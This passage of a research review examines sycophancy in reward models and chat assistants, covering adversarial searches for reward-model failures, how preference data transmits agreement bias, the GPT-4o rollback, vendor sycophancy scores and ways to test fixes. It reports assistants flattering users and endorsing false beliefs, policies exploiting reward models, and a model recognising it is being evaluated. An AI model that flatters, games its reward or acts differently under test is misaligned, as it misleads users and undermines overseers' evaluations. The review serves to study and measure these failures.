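Here r₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, r₂ is the score from a second reward model, and λ is about 10. If r₁ is too low, the attacker receives a large penalty instead. Its reward is therefore highest when it writes answers that the first reward model scores high and the second scores very low.

Bukharin and colleagues used no human labelers for this step. They assumed that each answer the attack produced was bad, paired it with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, and labeled the ordinary answer the winner. They added about 1,000 of these comparisons to the original data, retrained the reward model from scratch, and repeated the attack. After two rounds, the attack stopped working.

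Human judges confirmed that the search had found real failures in three leading reward models, rating the attacker's answer worse than the ordinary one in 79% to 100% of cases. Policies trained against a reward model hardened this way kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual, but the whole procedure used about three times as much compute. Adding many more than 1,000 comparisons made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacker's answers were too similar to each other.

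Bukharin and colleagues describe failures in three reward models. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. None of the failures they describe involved agreement.

The attack reward makes a shared bias hard to find. Suppose both reward models give the answer that calls the oak safe a score of 1. With λ = 10, the attacker's reward is 1 − 10 = −9. Gibberish that scores 1 on the first reward model and −2 on the second gets a reward of 21. Training therefore steers the attacker away from answers that both reward models score highly. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss answers that every reward model overrates. Answers that agree with the user may well be among these, since all five reward models tested by Fein and colleagues followed some wrong hints from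 users.

The automatic labels could also make agreement bias worse. Adv-RM picks its winners from ordinary answers that the attacked reward model scores above average. In the earlier example, 30% of the starting model's answers endorsed the saying, and each scored 0.405 above every correction. Only the endorsements scored above average, so every winner would call the oak safe.

In a later method, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) generate good answers that the reward model underrates and bad answers that it overrates. They get the good answers by steering a policy aligned with the raters' choices toward low scores, and the bad answers by steering a policy trained on reversed choices toward high scores. They label each answer good or bad according to which policy wrote it. If the raters preferred agreement, however, the policy aligned with their choices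 will tend to write agreeing answers, and the method will label them good.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the repaired reward models on padding, capital letters, repetition and misspellings, but not on agreement. They suggest having people label the discovered answers in a further round. For agreement, this would help only if the new raters judged mixed pairs better than the first raters did.

### An earlier experiment on the policy

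The closest experiment to the three-user design is older and fine-tuned the policy, with no reward model involved. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) turned 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment. In each prompt, an invented professor agreed or disagreed with a claim and asked for the model's view. The correct reply depended only on whether the claim was true, so the professor's opinion did not help predict it.

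Wei and colleagues first removed the claims that a model misclassified when the prompt included no opinion. They reasoned that the labels would be effectively random for claims the model couldn't classify correctly, and that training on them would teach it to agree or disagree at random.

"Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models" (Wei et al., 2023) tested Google's Flan-PaLM models on false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user gave no opinion, all but the smallest model rejected the sums almost every time, but when the user agreed with a sum, the models tended to agree too. The models were then fine-tuned on synthetic examples in which whether a claim was true did not depend on the user's opinion of it. Afterward, the larger models rejected the false sums almost every time, even when the user agreed with them. On political and philosophical questions with no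 right answer, the fine-tuned models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often.

Without the filter, a model with 62 billion parameters behaved erratically after training. The smallest model, with 8 billion, accepted every false sum that the user endorsed, with or without the filter. Wei and colleagues suspect it passed the filter by guessing. These models are obsolete, but the result fits later evidence that reward models rely most on the user's view where they have the least knowledge. The same prompts could be turned into comparisons for a reward model, but they would still need filtering.

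*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a successor method that uses the policy's own answers as labels. The policy answers a plain question, then learns to give the same answer when the user says they prefer a wrong option. The researchers generated the answers with the current policy because training on answers from an older, weaker model would give it outdated habits. But the training set has no examples in which the user prefers the right option, so it protects less against over-correction than Wei and colleagues' set.

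### How neutral comparisons can carry the trait

Relabelling works on comparisons that someone can recognise as harmful. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where sycophancy came from comparisons that looked harmless.

They studied OLMo 3, one of the open models that Yang and colleagues examined. The 7-billion-parameter version answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly, and a simulated user then challenged it with messages such as "Are you sure?" Before preference training, it switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, it switched 31.6% of the time.

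Blank and colleagues had a language model judge all 259,786 comparisons to check for the most obvious possible cause, labels that favoured agreement. In mixed pairs, the answer that endorsed the user's claim won 87.3% of the time when the claim was true but only 10.6% of the time when it was false, so an audit would have found little wrong with these labels.

The cause was mostly which models had written the answers. For about half of the comparisons, OLMo's developers had used a recipe called delta learning, in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every winning answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every losing answer. The recipe is based on the assumption that the larger model's answers are better. But the larger model also gave in to challenges 13.6% of the time, compared with only 0.6% for the smaller one.

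The reward that best explains such labels is

r(answer) = ln(p_large(answer) / p_small(answer))

where p_large and p_small are the probabilities that the two models give to the answer. Training on this reward pushes the policy toward whatever the large model is more likely to write, and away from whatever the small model is more likely to write. One comparison might be about a recipe and the next about a spreadsheet, with no sign of sycophancy in either. Together, they make the policy more like the large model in general, including in how readily it gives way.

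Blank and colleagues tested this by changing which models wrote the answers. Training on the delta-learning comparisons alone raised the switching rate to 35% or 38% (the paper gives both figures), and swapping the winners and losers reduced it to 0.6%. They also trained policies on answers from 15 pairs of models. The log ratio of the two models' switching rates explained 76% of the variation in the policies' switching rates. Training on only the winning answers, by imitation, produced less than half the increase that DPO did.

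Swapping the labels isn't a usable fix, because it also trains the policy to write like the weaker model. Accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56% to 39%, although much of the drop came from long-winded replies that the test cut off before the answer.

### Why filtering failed

Blank and colleagues looked for a few thousand comparisons that caused sycophancy and that a developer could delete. They used a method that measures how a model's activations change during preference training, then finds the comparisons whose winning and losing answers differ in the same direction. Removing the 60,000 closest matches did not reduce sycophancy, although the same method had eliminated 63% of another unwanted behaviour with the removal of 30,000 comparisons.

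A second method also failed to find especially harmful comparisons. Blank and colleagues picked the 25,000 comparisons that best matched an instruction to yield to social pressure. Training on these with OLMo's settings produced no more sycophancy than training on 25,000 picked at random.

The amount of data mattered much more. Training on 10,000 random delta-learning comparisons gave a switching rate of 14.3%, barely above the starting level. The rate was 27.3% with 50,000 comparisons and 31.1% with 75,000, about the same as with the whole dataset. A developer could therefore delete more than 70% of the data without removing the trait, and deleting enough to remove it would also remove most of what the policy was supposed to learn.

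This result complicates Shapira and colleagues' account, which traces sycophancy to raters' choices in mixed pairs. Here those choices favoured correction, and sycophancy rose anyway. Their theorems still hold, because they concern comparisons on the same kind of prompt as the one where the sycophancy appears. OLMo's data had almost no users who challenged an answer, with only 11 comparisons involving a factual correction. Labels that favoured correcting false claims in ordinary messages did not teach the model to resist challenges.

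The test is narrow. When the challenge named a particular wrong option, the policy switched its answer 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after, so neutral comparisons can't explain that form of sycophancy. The policy trained with swapped labels still switched 81.7% of the time. Every challenged answer was correct, so the test can't distinguish a policy that gives way to false challenges from one that has become more open to all corrections, including valid ones.

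Blank and colleagues trained only policies, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But the formula for the reward also describes the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward model for the same comparisons, so a reward model could plausibly pick up sycophancy in the same way. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing winning and losing answers from models about equally sycophantic, for instance by having a judge select from a large pool. Using human raters might not prevent the problem. If raters usually prefer answers from the more capable model, and that model is more sycophantic, their choices could pass on sycophancy even when no rater favours agreement.

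### When the right label is missing

Training on counterfactual users can remove a reward model's deference even if no one knows the correct answer. Suppose the raters believe the saying about lightning and label the false answer the winner for all three users. The pushes on the agreement weight still cancel when that weight is zero, so the reward model stops favouring whatever the user believes. But it also learns from all three comparisons the false claim that the oak is safe. An AI judge's labels may be no better, as Gemma's rankings in *From Constitutions to Control* showed.

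Many claims have no label that a developer could look up. In OLMo's data, the judge classed 28% of about 20,000 users' views as unverifiable, rather than true or false. For a contested claim, a developer can still require the label to stay the same whichever side the user takes. For example, an answer that defends modern art and an equally good one that criticises it could count as a tie. For a matter of taste, the label should change with the user, so the developer has to separate preferences from claims before copying any labels.

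New comparisons also protect only against forms of agreement similar to those they contain. Removing the effect of a planted phrase, as Ng and colleagues did, doesn't show that a reward model will avoid favoring agreement when a user reveals an opinion through a loaded question. Searching automatically for new forms may not solve this either, since the attacks that Adv-RM found on one reward model rarely worked on another.

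Even training on equal numbers of right and wrong users has a drawback, because it teaches the reward model to ignore the user's opinion, which can be useful evidence. If users are right 80% of the time, a reward model that can't tell which answer is true can still pick the true one 80% of the time by agreeing with them. After balanced training, it picks the true answer only half the time. Wei and colleagues' filter avoids this by leaving out claims that a model doesn't know, but those are also the claims on which the model is most likely to defer to a user who is wrong.

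## Observation of deployed assistants

Companies that release assistants change many parts of the training at once and usually publish only a description of how the result behaves. In the best-documented case, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted during the rollback, and gave more detail about the training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on 2 May.

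### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

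OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it is also a form of author-coupled labelling, since the people who click the buttons wrote the prompts.

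In OpenAI's view, the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and the thumbs data probably made the shift worse. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal puts the correction about the oak ahead by 1 point, and the thumbs signal puts the agreeing answer ahead by 2. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the agreeing answer's total lead is

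2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

If the two signals stay the same, the correction leads by 0.4 when the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.2, and the agreeing answer leads by 0.2 when the weight is 0.4. If a model initially agrees 30% of the time, training at pressure 5 would lower agreement to 5% with the 0.2 weight and raise it to 54% with the 0.4 weight.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also included newer training data and changes to how the model handled memory, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not publish results for a version trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem that signal caused.

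OpenAI's posts also don't explain what the primary signal was. If it came from a reward model trained on human comparisons, the episode would suggest that such a model can restrain sycophancy. If it came mostly from written rules or AI judges, the episode would be very little evidence about models trained on human comparisons. The posts are better evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers.

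### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy specifically, although its researchers were already working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

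The users' approval was weak evidence because the A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that the update had added to training. An assistant that had learned to earn a thumbs-up would likely earn more of them. The test also measured side-by-side preferences and usage, but flattery could raise both. Immediate satisfaction had been just as poor a guide in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment.

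Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers from users over the testers' vague unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI promised to treat problems with model behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results looked good and the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. In its shorter post, the company said it would revise how it collects feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

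Measuring long-term satisfaction should help when users eventually discover a mistake, as in the hindsight experiments, but people may never find out that praise was undeserved. A developer who measured satisfaction by return visits could reward flattery again, because it made participants in Myra Cheng and colleagues' advice experiments more willing to come back.

### What developers have reported since

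OpenAI addressed sycophancy more directly in its next major model, GPT-5, through a form of reward decomposition. According to the system card, the safety report published with the model in August 2025, the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training.

Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores for two versions of GPT-5 in *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* and preliminary results from real users in *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online research note that checks companies' claims, gives results for Anthropic's models from Petri, a tool that uses language models to hold simulated conversations with an assistant and grade its behaviour. Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 5 with the earlier Sonnet 4.6 in its own alignment assessment. The companies that made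 the models reported all the results in the table themselves.

| Model | Baseline | Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, main version | GPT-4o | Sycophancy score on fixed prompts | 5.2, against 14.5 |
| GPT-5, thinking version | GPT-4o | Sycophancy score on fixed prompts | 4, against 14.5 |
| GPT-5, main version | GPT-4o | Prevalence of sycophancy in early A/B tests | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paying users |
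| Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Sycophancy on the Petri set | 70% to 85% lower |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sycophancy in Anthropic's alignment assessment | "markedly improved" |

The results for GPT-5 are the most informative because they cover both prepared prompts and real use. The main version's sycophancy score on prepared prompts fell by 64%, close to the fall in real use, so the improvement probably wasn't confined to the prepared prompts. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the sycophancy reward.

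A percentage reduction is harder to interpret without a starting rate. A 75% reduction could mean that sycophantic answers fell from 20% to 5% of all answers, or from 2% to 0.5%. Reducing sycophancy may also make an assistant too discouraging. Anthropic qualified its result for Sonnet 5 with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. A wet blanket is someone who dampens other people's enthusiasm, so the caveat suggests over-correction.

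*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of how Anthropic assessed a 2026 model, points out that the graders came largely from the same model family as the model under test. Their agreement that it behaved well may only reflect shared assumptions. A sycophancy grader that treated the saying about lightning as true, for example, would not mark down an assistant for endorsing it.

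OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the company's newest flagship model in long conversations with simulated users, who try to draw it into unsafe answers about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Astra broke OpenAI's policies less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas. An assistant that encourages emotional reliance may also flatter its users, but a score for emotional reliance doesn't measure how often the assistant flatters them or endorses their false beliefs.

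Astra also made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing mistakes. Using flagged conversations is a sensible way to find hard cases, but it will tend to miss sycophancy because users flag the errors they notice. Someone who believes the oak is safe has no reason to flag an answer that says so.

Anthropic's newest results are similarly broad. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the company's best scores to date on an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios. The audit also covers behaviour such as taking hard-to-reverse actions, so the record scores needn't mean an equally large improvement in how the model responds to mistaken users. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that its results on user wellbeing, bias and integrity were broadly comparable to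 those of Claude Opus 5, and that it was slightly more even-handed on political prompts.

Simulated tests also become less reliable when a model recognises them. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage and found that it mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence that Astra was well aligned. Apollo was not testing for sycophancy, and a model is probably less likely to suspect a test when asked a casual question about an oak than when invited to commit sabotage. Still, developers measuring how often an assistant flatters people should use real conversations rather than staged ones where possible.

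### An outside comparison, with and without a profile

Developers measure sycophancy in different ways, so their figures can't be used to rank assistants. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on the same SycoDrift messages described earlier. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, and ranged from GPT-4o Mini to Claude 4.6 Opus. When given no personal context, they agreed inappropriately with between 0.18% and 47.88% of the 3,298 messages, depending on the model.

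Such a wide range shows that this level of sycophancy is avoidable in chat assistants. The scores don't measure how often people encounter sycophancy in practice, because the messages are designed to draw out agreement. An assistant with a very low score could also be over-correcting, which SycoDrift can't detect.

On average, the assistants agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to criticism, compared with 16.6% from users in the middle and 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. Human raters' preference for agreeable answers was also generally stronger when the user was defensive. The assistants may have learned this pattern from human choices or by imitating ordinary conversation, in which people avoid arguing with somebody who has made up their mind.

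Bhattacharjee and colleagues then tested the effect of giving an assistant information about the user, which many assistants with a memory now have. They placed a one-paragraph profile in the system prompt, an earlier conversation of about 32,000 tokens before the message, or both. The table gives the average change for the 14 models, compared with the same messages on their own.

| Context before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
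|---|---|
| Profile of the same user | +6.97 |
| Profile of a very different user | +0.35 |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| Long conversation with the same user | +1.70 |
| Long conversation with a very different user | +2.2 |
| Profile of the same user, then the technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Profile of the same user, then that user's conversation | +3.53 |

A matching profile directly before the message had the largest effect. It raised the rate for every model, and the average rose from just over a fifth of messages to more than a quarter. The increase was only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus but 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The small change with somebody else's profile could be due to chance, so extra text about a person isn't enough to cause the increase unless it fits the user who is writing.

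One possible explanation is that some profiles describe people who dislike being contradicted, and the assistants were respecting that preference. Two language models rated how strongly each profile suggested a wish for agreement. Profiles with higher ratings had a slightly larger effect, but this accounts for little of the overall rise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that the pattern is only a correlation. Even if a user wants support, that would justify using a kinder tone but not endorsing a false claim.

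The effect of conversations is harder to explain. A chat with a different person raised sycophancy slightly more than a chat with the same user, while a technical conversation of the same length lowered it. A personal conversation may make the assistant more agreeable, whoever it is about. OpenAI had similarly said that memory sometimes made GPT-4o more sycophantic, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

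A yes-or-no measure can miss smaller changes in the models that score best. Some models that rarely agreed outright still moved from gently challenging a claim to staying neutral when they had the profile. The 0-to-6 agreeability scale captures this change, but the rate of inappropriate agreement often does not, so the 0.3-point increase in that rate for Claude 4.6 Opus may understate the profile's effect on it.

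Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the responses in this experiment and was also one of the 14 models tested. To check for bias toward its own responses, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared its rate of inappropriate agreement with the average for the other 13 models. Its rate was 0.68 points higher on average, so there was no sign of a large bias in its own favour. But the margin of error in each condition was about ±10 points, so the check could have missed a moderate bias. Such a bias would matter less for the effect of the profile, because the same grader judged each model with and without the profile.

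### The reward model behind the assistant

In the profile experiment, one paragraph moved GPT-4o Mini's rate by more than 21 points with no change to the weights or the reward model. OpenAI's emergency change to the system prompt also altered GPT-4o's behaviour without altering what training had rewarded. Sycophancy in an assistant therefore doesn't prove that its reward model favours agreement.

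A very low sycophancy rate shows that a finished assistant can resist agreement on a given test. It doesn't prove that the developer has repaired a reward model trained on human preferences, because developers have many ways to lower the rate. OpenAI trained Astra on a large set of examples of how the Model Spec applies to real situations, and it attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. It also used GPT-5's sycophancy score directly as a reward. Other developers use AI judges with written rules, or train the assistant to have a particular character.

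The oak example shows why an assistant's behaviour can't reveal which method reduced its sycophancy. Suppose one developer's reward model still scores the agreeing answer 0.405 higher than the correction, but a separate sycophancy penalty subtracts 1.405 from the agreeing answer's reward. Another developer has repaired the reward model itself, so it scores the correction 1.0 higher with no penalty. In both cases the total reward favours the correction by 1.0. Starting from 30% agreement, training at pressure 5 produces two assistants that each endorse the saying 0.3% of the time, so a user couldn't tell from talking to them which reward model had the bias.

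The two reward models could behave very differently after the next update, because only the first has a penalty that its developer could cut. If the developer cut it to 0.3 to make room for another goal, the agreeing answer would again score higher, by 0.105, and the same training would produce an assistant that endorses the saying 42% of the time. OpenAI's account of April 2025 describes a similar failure, in which new signals diluted the one that had been restraining sycophancy. An outsider could spot this danger in advance by scoring mixed pairs with each reward model, but developers seldom publish the reward models behind their commercial assistants.

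## What evidence would show that a fix had worked

Scoring mixed pairs can show that a reward model still favours agreement, but a good result on that test doesn't prove that a repair worked. The repaired model might score the correction about the oak higher, but also give higher scores to answers that contradict users who are right. It might overrate a few flattering answers that the test didn't include, or the repair might have replaced its bias toward agreement with another bias. A developer needs several measurements to rule out these problems, because each one detects failures that the others miss.

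### Change only the user's opinion

The design with three users can test a reward model as well as train one. The warning and the false answer stay the same for every user, so if the gap between their scores changes from one user to the next, the user's opinion must have caused the change. Shapira and colleagues compared one set of agreeing answers with a different set of corrections, so they couldn't rule out the effects of tone or length.

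The developer should also vary how the user expresses the opinion. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the type of input, its perspective and the certainty the user expresses all affect how sycophantic a model's answers are. A reward model that doesn't favor agreement when the user writes "I think the oak is safe" may still favor it when the user sounds sure. Another version of the message should attribute the claim to someone else, to check whether the reward model favors agreement with the user in particular or with any claim in the prompt.

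Requiring that the user's opinion have no effect at all would go too far, because it is useful evidence when the reward model doesn't know the answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and users who state a view on such questions are right 80% of the time. The reward model's own knowledge gives answer A a 60% chance of being right, and the user says B. By Bayes' rule, the odds of B against A are

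(0.4 × 0.8) : (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 : 0.12

so B is now 73% likely. A reward model that ignored the user would pick the worse answer. If its own knowledge had given A a 99% chance, the same remark would have raised B only from 1% to about 4%, and A should still win.

The test therefore needs two groups of factual questions. On questions that the reward model answers correctly without help, a wrong opinion from the user should never change which answer scores highest. Fein and colleagues tested only these questions because accepting guidance on the others could be reasonable. On questions that the reward model can't answer without help, it should defer to users about as much as their accuracy justifies. To estimate that accuracy, the developer has to check a sample of real users' claims topic by topic, since people are probably more reliable about their own work than about lightning.

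Contested claims need a third group. One more person's opinion adds almost no evidence where experts have long disagreed, so the user's opinion should barely affect the score. If the reward model scores a defence of modern art higher for a user who likes it and an attack higher for a user who doesn't, and neither user gave a reason, the model is only rewarding agreement.

### Count wrongful disagreement as well

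Suppose a reward model scores answers to 1,000 messages, 800 from users who are right and 200 from users who are wrong. It scores the true answer above the false one by 3 points on the 60% of questions it handles well and by 0.5 points on the rest, and it adds 1 point for agreeing with the user. The developer then subtracts 2 points from every answer that agrees, so agreement now lowers an answer's score by a net 1 point.

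| Reward model | True answer's lead when the user is wrong | True answer's lead when the user is right | Wrongful agreement | Wrongful disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 2 or −0.5 | 4 or 1.5 | 80 of 200 | 0 of 800 |
| After the fix | 4 or 1.5 | 2 or −0.5 | 0 of 200 | 320 of 800 |

After the fix, stating a false belief no longer helps the false answer, and wrongful agreement drops from 40% to zero. But the reward model now prefers answers that contradict 320 users who are right, so its total errors rise from 80 to 320. A test without valid claims, such as SycoDrift, would miss all 320 errors.

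*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating such a test with the correction at partial strength. If some weaker version improves the results, the original correction was too strong. If none does, the correction is removing information that the reward model needs. Here, half the penalty would remove every error, because this imaginary reward model would favour the correct answer on every question without the user's opinion. A real one would sometimes favour the wrong answer, and the opinion of a user who is right can then tip it towards the correct one.

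The developer should report the two error rates separately, since a single accuracy score depends on how many users in the test are right. If the 1,000 messages had come from 200 users who were right and 800 who were wrong, the same fix would have cut total errors from 320 to 80.

### Use forms of agreement that the fix has not seen

A reward model that has learned to ignore "Yes, you are right." may still reward agreement in other words. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list seven ways for an answer to endorse a claim, including agreeing openly, leaving out a relevant concern and matching the user's certainty. A reward model that has memorised the forms used in training will pass a test that uses only those forms.

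The test should cover at least four other kinds of agreement. A user can imply a belief without stating it. For instance, asking how long to wait under the oak now that lightning has already hit it implies that lightning won't hit it again. A user can also push back several times against a correct answer, ask for praise of weak work, or want approval for treating somebody badly. The test also needs cases of each kind where agreement is right, so some of the implied beliefs should be true, some of the challenged answers should be wrong, some of the work should be good, and some of the people asking for approval should have behaved well.

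Fixes often fail to transfer between these forms. Models trained by Mohsin and colleagues gave in to wrong suggestions less often but endorsed users' moral views as readily as before. Lamparth and colleagues also cite work by Cheng and colleagues in which uncritical acceptance of a user's flawed premise was especially hard to reduce by training on comparisons.

A test's result can also depend on its format. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. For each post, the model gave written advice and, separately, a one-word verdict. A language-model judge labelled whether the advice endorsed the poster. This label matched the verdict only 72.1% of the time, so a developer who tests only one-word verdicts could miss much of the endorsement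 in the advice people read.

### Optimise hard against the repaired model

A policy can find answers that no fixed test includes. The theory described earlier implies that a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even when agreeing answers score lower on average. Suppose one in a thousand of the starting model's answers is flattering enough that the reward model scores it above any other kind of answer. A test that draws 64 answers to a prompt would have a 6% chance of including such an answer, while best-of-4,096 sampling would return one 98% of the time.

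Reinforcement learning can favour even rarer answers. Suppose the starting model writes an answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores it 4 points above all the others. Best-of-4,096 would find it only 0.4% of the time. Perfect training at pressure 5 would multiply its odds by e^20, or about 485 million, and the policy would then write it more than 99% of the time. Real training is far from perfect and may never sample the answer. One clean run is therefore weak evidence that the fix worked, and the developer should repeat the training with different random seeds.

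A policy trained too far against a reward model can score higher while its true quality falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far a policy could move from its starting point before this happened. Rubric-based rewards can have the same problem. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a weak language model checked answers against a rubric and rewarded the policy for each item met. During training, the share of newly credited items that a panel of stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%.

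Good scores on standard tests can't replace this step, because they are a useful but imperfect guide to how well a policy optimised against the reward model will perform. In another experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimised a policy against each. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with policy performance of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

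A correction can also pass a test on pooled data but fail in use, as Huang and colleagues' length adjustment did. When Lamparth and colleagues used AllenAI's reward model to choose among 64 answers to each maths problem, the adjustment lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The developer should optimise one policy against the original reward model and another against the repaired one, then compare both kinds of error as pressure increases. The comparison is fair only if the two reward models' scores are equally spread out. Suppose a fix just halves every score. The rankings stay the same, but training at pressure 5 now has the effect that training at pressure 2.5 had before. In the oak example, agreement would rise from 30% to 54% instead of 76.5%, so the fix would seem to have helped. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of scores before and after a repair. They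 also recommend using at least two starting models from different families.

### Look for the bias that takes over

Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated bias substitution, the switch from one bias to another, with length rather than agreement. They trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the tests with right and wrong hints. The corrected reward was

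r′ = r − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At λ = 8, an answer loses 8 points for every 100 tokens. They ran the training four times at each setting, for 600 steps each time, and tested the results on new questions.

For each trivia question, the model had to give an answer and the probability that it was correct. In the pushback test, a user questioned the model's answer, as in Sharma and colleagues' "Are you sure?" tests. The table shows averages over the four runs.

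| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error (0 is ideal) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Ability of stated confidence to tell right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
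| Correct answers abandoned after pushback | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |
| All answers changed after pushback | 72% | 67% | 71% | 70% |

With the length penalty, the policy became much worse at answering trivia questions and slightly more confident, but a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the penalty a success. The runs without a penalty show no such damage, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause it. Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty discouraged hedging because hedging takes up words, and that the policy instead earned reward by sounding confident, which reward models tend to favour.

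The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those points and higher confidence for 4. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model relied more on confidence after the change, or whether the policy refused more questions. With only four runs at λ = 8, the margin of error on trivia accuracy is wide, from 29% to 52%. All the runs used the same policy, reward model and set of prompts.

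Sycophancy did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the starting model already gave in so often that it had little room to get worse. The experiment shows that the usual checks can miss serious damage, but it doesn't show that removing another bias increases sycophancy or that removing agreement bias creates a new bias.

The Reddit posts give a more specific reason to measure length and agreement together. Written advice that endorsed the poster was on average 124.5 characters shorter than advice that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), probably because contradicting someone takes more explanation. A penalty on length could therefore favour endorsement, and a penalty on agreement could favour long answers. But Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which a policy trained to exploit either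 long-windedness or sycophancy became both more long-winded and more sycophantic. A developer therefore has to measure whether agreement rises or falls with length.

They also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't settle the matter. The idea is easiest to see in a reward that adds equal amounts for agreement, confidence and truth, which all follow normal distributions among the starting model's answers. If the developer removes the part for agreement, the optimised policy changes as follows, with k for optimisation pressure as before:

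change in truth = −k × Cov(agreement, truth)

change in confidence = −k × Cov(agreement, confidence)

Both covariances are taken over the starting model's answers. Removing the reward for agreement makes the policy less truthful if the model's users are usually right, because agreement and truth then go together, and more truthful if they are usually wrong. A test on fixed answers gives the same result in both cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Lamparth and colleagues construct four starting models for which the same repair gets identical test scores but leads to four different outcomes, from a clean success to a loss of quality. The tester can tell these outcomes apart by also measuring the optimised policies.

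Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another unwanted feature as substitution, even a decrease, as long as true quality doesn't improve. A developer should therefore report the direction of each change. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and they accept that this supports only a claim of "no substitution within the measured panel." A policy could still exploit an unmeasured feature.

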